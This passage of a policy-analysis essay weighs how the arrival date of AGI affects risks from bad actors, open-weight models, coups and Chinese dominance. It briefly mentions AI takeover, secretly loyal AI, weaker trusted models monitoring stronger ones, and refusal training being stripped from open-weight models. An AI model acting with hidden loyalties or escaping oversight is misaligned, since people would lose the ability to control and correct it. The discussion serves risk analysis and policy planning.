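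The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and they did the tasks separately. But they had only about 156 hours in total, and a terrorist group could take longer or recruit a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test many more designs than before.

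AI helps novices much more with biology on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The review reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks. This could mean that planning is now easy and that a lack of practical skill holds novices back.

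A reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. The researchers went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, the original results implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to as much as 41%. Many people had failed because of bad advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

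Better advice might therefore help novices more today, but as of October 2026 there was no known comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The 2025 result becomes less relevant with each new model, so it would be a poor basis for policy in the 2030s.

Even a large benefit to novices might raise the overall danger by less than one would expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The same kind of forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in the 2025 trial, about five times the actual figure, so their judgement on this subject deserves some caution.

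### Should developers publish their models?

Sam Altman's original answer to Dr. Evil, that many good people with AI would stop a few bad ones, is still the main defence of open-weight models. The strongest form of this argument today is about stopping presidents and company heads more than terrorists. If only two or three companies have powerful AI, whoever controls those companies can cut off anyone they like. UK AISI notes that users can run open-weight models without sending any data to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or withdraw them. A legislature, newspaper or opposition party that had downloaded one could keep using it even if the government ordered every AI company to cut that organisation off.

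Outsiders can also check a published model for hidden loyalties, though a government that planned to abuse AI could keep its best system private.

How much protection this gives depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is steady, a court or legislature facing a president with a better model could still get useful advice from a public model four to seven months behind. In a fast takeoff, even a lag that short could leave the public model far behind. Computing power also limits the protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A newspaper could rent enough machines to run a few copies but could not match a government running millions.

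The first argument against publishing a model is that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its use, ban attackers and repair weak safeguards. It can do none of this once people have their own copies, and they can often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, the best rate among comparable open-weight models. Such refusals protect mainly against casual misuse. Safeguards hardly affected UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

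Publication also helps defenders, but not always as much as attackers. A company can use an open-weight model to find flaws in its own software, but it has to repair every serious one, while an attacker needs to find only one. The imbalance may be worse in biology, because a vaccine needs trials and factories however quickly AI designs it. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for defending against hacking, where defenders can often act within days, than against biological weapons.

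Someone who fears a coup more than a pandemic could reasonably want open-weight models, while someone who fears a pandemic more might want to ban them. A compromise would be to delay publication when tests reveal a specific dangerous ability, until defences are ready. Toner supports limited delays of this kind, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview similarly gave some defenders time. But every leading developer would have to cooperate for this to work. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 come from Chinese companies, so an American law would not prevent their publication. If these companies kept catching up in four to seven months, an American ban would reduce the public's protection against concentrated power without keeping similar models from attackers for long.

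### What a later date changes

Many attackers do not need AGI. Models well short of it can already help with hacking, and a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might also come before AGI. If AGI comes between 2036 and 2046, people could live with such models for ten years or more before it arrives. Whether that is better than AGI arriving sooner depends on why it takes that long.

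If all AI progress slows down, dangerous abilities will arrive later and less often. The buffer may also grow. If open-weight models stayed eight points behind on Epoch AI's index while the whole field advanced at half its present speed, a four-month lag would become eight months, and the 20-month exposure in the example would shrink to 16. Defenders would also have fewer new threats to handle at once.

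AGI could instead be late because progress stops just short of it, after models have become dangerous. Attackers would then have powerful tools throughout the wait, and more people would get them as training costs fell. The wait would be much less dangerous if society used it to build defences. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without good defences and 0.1% with them. If the defences are ready after 20 months, the total chance over ten years is about 2.5%. If nobody builds them, it is about 9.6%.

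An early AGI would shorten this period, but it would also spread. If a company built AGI in early 2029 and open-weight developers stayed four to seven months behind, attackers could have their own copies by the end of that year. Defenders would have to rely on AGI to speed up their work. Some people think the newest models can always defend against older ones, and Toner agrees that this can work to some extent, for instance when a new model finds the flaws an older one would exploit. But a reader of her essay warned that "automation isn't automatic", so defenders would still have to prepare. Hospitals and power companies would have to install the repairs, and some of their machines run software that nobody has updated for years.

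Ten extra years would give those organisations time to replace their oldest systems, and governments time to build vaccine factories, stockpile masks, monitor for new diseases and require companies to screen DNA orders. Masks and disease monitoring are especially useful because they help against a pathogen that nobody has predicted. All of this is slow physical work, so biological defence would probably gain more from a later AGI than cyber defence, where better AI can do more of the work.

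Attackers would also gain from the extra time. GovAI expects that laboratory work may eventually be automated, which could remove the practical difficulties that most participants in the 2025 trial failed to overcome. A terrorist in 2040 might send instructions to a robotic laboratory, so the companies running these laboratories would need to check their customers and orders. Nobody has to do this on a large scale yet, and a later date for AGI would give governments time to write the rules before such laboratories become common.

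Waiting more than 30 years would add less protection. Most known defences would take less than ten years to build, and some danger would remain afterwards. With the same illustrative figures, the total chance of a catastrophic attack would rise from 2.5% over ten years to 4.4% over thirty. The extra decades would help mainly if researchers used them to develop a much better defence, such as a vaccine that worked against nearly any virus. They would do little good if governments postponed the work because AGI still seemed far away. A country that began preparing in 2027 and faced AGI in 2031 could be safer than one that began in 2039 and faced it in 2040.

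## How the assumed date changes estimates of the danger

A later AGI would reduce some of the dangers from bad actors and increase others, so comparing the danger of different dates requires weighing these changes against each other. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is an attempt to do this with numbers. Mia and Will, the researchers who made the estimates, call it a rough research note and have little confidence in its results. But they show most of their inputs, so readers who disagree with one can change it and see how the results change.

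### Forethought's estimate

Mia and Will compared three worlds in which AI can do all AI research and development without people by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This could happen somewhat before AGI, since a system might be excellent at AI research and still poor at other work. The 2035 and 2045 dates fall close to the two ends of the 10-to-20-year period, and 2027 falls before it. Mia and Will made no estimate for an arrival more than 30 years away.

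They assumed that no AI takeover happens, so the danger comes from the people in charge. They define extreme power concentration as fewer than 20 people ending up in control of approximately all of the world's resources within about a century. This definition is narrow. The group that Scott Alexander imagines, a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and American officials, would count only if it had fewer than 20 members. Mia points out that a world could count as having avoided the problem even if just 100 people held power.

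Mia's estimate depends on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage and how likely a tiny group is to take control of that country. The risk is

P(US dominates) × P(coup if it does) + P(China dominates) × P(extreme concentration if it does).

For 2027 this gives 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237, or about 24%. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
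|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US dominates | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup risk if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that China dominates | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Risk of extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk that comes from US dominance | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.45% |
| Risk that comes from Chinese dominance | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.45% |
| Mia's published total | 24% | 20% | 25% |
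| Will's published total | 19.9% | 13.5% | 19.9% |

Mia's published figure for 2045 is about two percentage points lower than her inputs imply. She describes the inputs as approximate, so she may have used her judgement to adjust the result. 2035 is the safest date and 2045 the most dangerous in both her published figures and those implied by her inputs, but in the published figures 2045 is only one percentage point worse than 2027.

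Will thinks Chinese dominance is much less likely. He gives a 90% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, falling to 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. If a country does gain one, the chance that it is the United States falls from 95% to 80% and then 50%. Assigning the remainder to China gives it a 4.5% chance of dominance in 2027, 15% in 2035 and 30% in 2045. Like Mia, he puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% if China dominates. If the United States dominates, he gives only a range of 10–20%, depending on the year. Assuming there is no such risk when no country dominates, his totals imply an American risk of about 21% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 16% for 2045. He does not explain why it would rise again after 2035.

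AGI in 10 to 20 years could therefore arrive near the safest of the three dates or near the most dangerous one. If Mia's inputs change steadily between the three dates, the risk is about 21% in 2031, almost as low as in 2035, and about 24% in 2040, the same as in 2027. Most of the benefit of waiting would then come in the next four or five years, and a delay from 2031 to 2036 would reduce the risk very little.

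### Which assumptions matter

The next table shows that small changes to Mia's inputs can change the order of the dates. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's inputs | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| US coup risk in 2027 is 30% instead of 22% | 31% | 21% | 27% |
| China is no more likely to dominate in 2045 than in 2035, nor the US any less | 24% | 21% | 19% |
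| Chinese dominance carries the same concentration risk as US dominance | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| US coup risk stays at 22% whatever the date | 24% | 27% | 33% |

If the American coup risk in 2027 were only a little higher than Mia estimates, above about 26%, 2027 would be more dangerous than 2045. With Mia's published figure for 2045, the threshold drops to about 23.5%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented kind of coup that precisely. A reader who finds secretly loyal AI or a president with the best hacking tools slightly more plausible than Mia does would therefore consider 2027 the most dangerous date.

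The assumption about China matters even more. If Chinese dominance were no more likely than American dominance to put fewer than 20 people in control, a later date would always be safer. With Mia's other inputs, 2045 is the most dangerous date only if the Chinese risk is above about 41%, and it is the safest if that risk is below about 15%. Both researchers chose 50%, but neither derives it from anything else. China's weaker limits on its rulers are a good reason to put the Chinese risk above the American one, but they don't establish whether it is 30% or 60%, and that difference is enough to change whether 2045 is worse than 2027.

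In the last row of the table, the coup risk in the United States falls at later dates because Mia expects a slower takeoff and more preparation. Forethought gives two reasons to link a late arrival with a slow takeoff. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories, and the faster of these processes will probably become automatic first. Second, if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer to arrive and will then improve more slowly.

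If governments deliberately delayed an AGI that was easy to build, it would arrive later, but the second reason for a slower takeoff would not apply. If they also made no use of the time, the American coup risk might stay near 22%. With Mia's other inputs unchanged, the total would then rise from 24% in 2027 to 27% in 2035 and 33% in 2045. Mia's figures are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate delay. An agreement between the United States and China might reduce the chance that either country dominates, which would change the result again.

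Counting the risk of AI takeover could also make the later date the safer one. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely at later dates, because researchers will know more and a slower takeoff would let them use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. However, today's systems learn from human writing, which may make it relatively easy to teach them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage. Forethought gives no figures for takeover. If the chance were 20% in 2027, adding Mia's 24% risk of concentration in the remaining cases would give a total of 39%. The total for 2045 would be the same if the chance of takeover fell to about 16%, and lower if it fell further, so a fairly small improvement in alignment would offset all the extra danger Mia sees in 2045.

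### War, disease and the leaders' values

Extreme power concentration is one of four factors that Mia and Will multiplied to estimate how likely the future is to be nearly as good as possible. They left out a fifth because they had no strong view on how it changes with the date of AGI.

| Chance of | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme power concentration | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
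| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Those people keeping and achieving good aims | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
| All four | 21 / 27 / 16% | 4.4 / 6.8 / 4.2% |

Mia published 14% for 2045, but her four factors multiply to about 16%. Will's published 4.3% also differs from the product of his factors, but rounding could explain the gap. With the corrected figure, Mia's estimates make 2035 about 1.75 times as good as 2045, instead of the 1.93 times she reported. Both researchers still rate 2035 as the best of the three dates.

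"Other catastrophes" means mainly wars and biological weapons, so this row covers terrorists and hostile states. Both researchers expect the danger to grow slightly with time. Mia thinks governments will have better protection against biological attacks by 2045, but more people will have been able to make a weapon for longer. She also thinks the longer wait adds to the risk of war. Her total rises only from 3% to 5%, far below the 20–27% for extreme power concentration. By these estimates, presidents, party leaders and company heads are a much greater danger than attackers, whichever date is assumed.

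The row on values covers whether power would go to people who, after careful reflection, would want roughly the right things. Selfish or malevolent leaders would fail this test, and many decent ones might too. Will's figures are so low partly because he takes seriously the possibility that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would pass. Mia suspects that decision-makers would be somewhat better if AGI came later, but she adjusts her figure only slightly for this. Her figure falls again for 2045, because she thinks Chinese dominance would then make it more likely that only a few people hold power.

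The two researchers put little trust in these estimates. Mia calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses". Before the exercise, both thought the future would probably go better if AGI came later, but they had not realised how much the chance of Chinese dominance would affect the result. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the earliest date look best. Their agreement on 2035 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they worked together and shared assumptions, including the 50% risk if China dominates.

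### Do people who expect AGI soon expect more harm?

Most people who give odds of disaster do not calculate them this way. But if an early date is more dangerous, and people believe it is, those who expect AGI soon should also expect more harm. The evidence that they do is mixed.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives the median year in which researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one, which is 10 to 20 years from now.

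Between 2023 and 2024, the expected date for AGI moved five years closer, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. The average estimate rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 average as 16.2%, and Portfolio gives the 2024 average as 18.3%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. Averages also cannot show whether the researchers who expect AGI soonest are the ones who fear it most.

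As in 2023, the wording made a large difference to the dates. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. The answers also depend on who replies. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses, received 1,580 usable responses, and thinks it probably had too few people from the leading companies. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question much like the one about extinction, their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, but the organisers also changed the wording slightly and asked two years later.

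A second survey suggests that many researchers expect AGI early without expecting it to be harmful. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian summary, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Only 29.1% expected AI to have a bad effect on humanity in the long run. Even if all of them were in that 66%, about 37% of the sample would still have expected AGI by about 2031 without expecting a bad effect. That is more than half of those who expected it early. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to treat expecting AGI early and expecting harm as the same belief.

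People who agree that AI will advance quickly can still disagree about its effects. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public about scenarios of AI progress. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that those who expected rapid progress disagreed greatly about how much it would change the economy.

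### What researchers want and fear

AI researchers are divided over whether progress should slow down, which suggests that most of them do not think an early AGI is clearly more dangerous. AI Impacts asked which global speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 survey, 34% chose a faster speed, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. Support for a much slower speed rose from 5% to 9%. About half of the same researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, so some of them must think that the benefits justify the risk or that slowing down would not reduce it.

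More of the researchers worried about bad actors than about AI with goals of its own. Between 69% and 72% were substantially or extremely concerned about each of several kinds of misuse and inequality over the next 30 years, including dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The share was 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers measure concern, not probability, so a researcher could consider misuse likely but an AI takeover much worse. The 30-year period covers both early arrival and arrival in 10 to 20 years, so the figures don't show which the researchers feared more.

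For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most frequent worries were that power would become concentrated and that companies would use AI to make rapid progress in secret. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

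That difference has at least two explanations. Company researchers see unreleased systems and may know more. But people who think AGI is close are also more likely to take a job building it, so the companies may be full of believers even if inside knowledge plays no part. Interviews with 25 people cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why the two beliefs often go together

People who expect AGI early tend to give higher risk estimates partly because some estimates only count harm before a fixed date. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, reports that the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 would have to give a low estimate for that period, even if they thought AGI would be extremely dangerous when it came.

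Suppose two people agree that AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. One thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. If a catastrophe would quickly follow AGI's arrival, they would estimate the risk of one in the next ten years at 14% and 4%. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about the date. If the question has no deadline, and both think AGI will come eventually, they would both answer 20%.

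Optimists sometimes use a late date as an argument in itself. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion down into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic opinions about human extinction to look for the disagreements underlying the others.

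Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of these root disagreements. Forecasts were especially divisive, making up 26% of root disagreements but only about 11% of everything the two sides said. Current facts accounted for 19% and values for only 11%. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. One of their root disagreements is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements follow from it. LeCun also argues that new methods spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, which would protect the world from both a single bad actor and a single rogue system.

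Ten of the optimistic guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. That is a good reason to expect little danger from superintelligence soon, but a much weaker reason to think a later AGI would be safe. The most common argument among pessimists was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and this argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

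The study is limited because podcast guests are an unusual group and Koçak and colleagues examined only their public statements, which might differ from their beliefs. Still, the finding suggests that more evidence about how AI develops could settle some of the dispute. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and also traced most of their disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, although few of them changed their minds.

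### Wishful thinking about the date

Among well-known forecasters, the people most afraid of AGI often seem to expect it soonest. Daniel Kokotajlo considers catastrophe likely and expects AGI very soon, while Yann LeCun considers the danger overstated and expects AGI to take much longer. If wishful thinking about the date were widespread, the most fearful people would tend to give the latest dates.

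This pattern doesn't prove that either man is free of bias. Fear can also make a danger seem closer than it is. Koçak and colleagues deliberately make no claims about motives. A person can check their own reasoning by imagining that somebody they trust completely will control the first AGI. If 2029 then starts to seem plausible, fear was affecting their forecast.

Forecasters' recent accuracy gives little help in deciding whose AGI dates to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected very advanced AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Large improvements in AI test scores may or may not lead to wider changes in society, so people who expect the same scores next year can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

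The two camps may also differ partly in emphasis. Toby Ord observes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people who are worried or excited about AI tend to talk about the next few years, because the consequences would be so large if AGI came then. More cautious people say that AGI is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. Ord thinks both are right. A listener could easily think the first group is predicting early AGI, when they are only saying that the possibility deserves attention.

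Ord's main warning about wishful thinking is for politicians. He expects many ministers who hear that experts disagree about the date to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't use the fact that experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet as an excuse to do nothing.

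### Planning for several dates

Ord advises planning for the whole range of plausible dates. Waiting for experts to agree would be a mistake, because they will probably keep disagreeing until AGI is almost here, and by then governments could take only hurried and clumsy measures.

Ord recommends hedging, by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. The world is least prepared for an early AGI, so preparing for one is especially valuable. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may have gone too far and may now be betting on an early date.

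Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. His median date is 2038, so a constitutional limit on the president's control of military AI that took effect that year would have about a 50% chance of being in time. If someone's best project would take five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it would still be their best about half the time after they allowed for the chance of AI arriving first.

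Starting soon still matters because few people work on AI safety and governance now, so an extra person can achieve more than they could later, when Ord expects the field to be more crowded. In some cases this advantage outweighs the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

People who fear bad actors have another reason to consider a range of dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might soften their views to keep their influence with today's president or company heads, because they expect these people to control it. Ord advises compromising less in this way the longer AGI may take. If AGI comes in 2040, the people they influenced may no longer be in power.

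### Where effort achieves most

The most dangerous date for AGI to arrive is not always the one at which work would do the most good. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the good a strategy could do if AGI came at a particular time. Someone deciding what to work on should multiply that leverage by the probability that AGI comes then.

To estimate the value of work against AI takeover, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future that follows, because preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever. Mia and Will rate the future after 2035 as 30–50% better than the future after 2027, so effort aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more to be equally worthwhile. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this.

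Donors are in a different position because they could not sensibly spend tens of billions of dollars in a single year. New organisations take time to build, and new staff take time to train. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow about two- to sixfold in eight years, if the community did not lose its money or its purpose. A slower takeoff would also give donors time to use AI systems as researchers, in far larger numbers than they could hire people.

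Preventing coups belongs to a separate category, which includes everything that improves the future if there is no AI takeover. Forethought multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding a takeover, since nobody benefits from a fair constitution if AI has already removed humans from power.

| Kind of work | AGI date at which it probably achieves most, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Direct work against AI takeover | Near the start of a period 2–10 years away |
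| Funding for work against AI takeover | Near the end of the same period |
| Preventing coups, and other ways to improve a future without takeover | More than 10 years away |

The recommendation about coups is the least certain, and Mia's figures give a reason to doubt it. If a programme of audits and laws could remove a tenth of the American coup risk at any date, it would reduce the total risk of extreme power concentration by about 1.9 percentage points in 2027 but only about 0.25 points in 2045, when she expects American dominance and American coups to be much less likely. Even if the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the programme would do almost six times as much good in 2027.

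The extra 18 years might make such a programme several times as effective, since one year is barely enough time to pass a law. But Forethought also expects people who work on AI safety to have less influence later. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies and would find it harder to reach the people running a government project or a Chinese one. Work against coups in the United States therefore seems more urgent than Forethought's general advice implies.

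Reducing the danger from AGI in 2045 would take different work. In Mia's calculation, 25 of the 27 percentage points come from Chinese dominance, and no American law or audit would remove them. Forethought suggests helping to build a strong AI safety community in China, which would matter most if AGI came late. This would probably take many years, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 and fears that a tiny group will control it would have good reason to start now.
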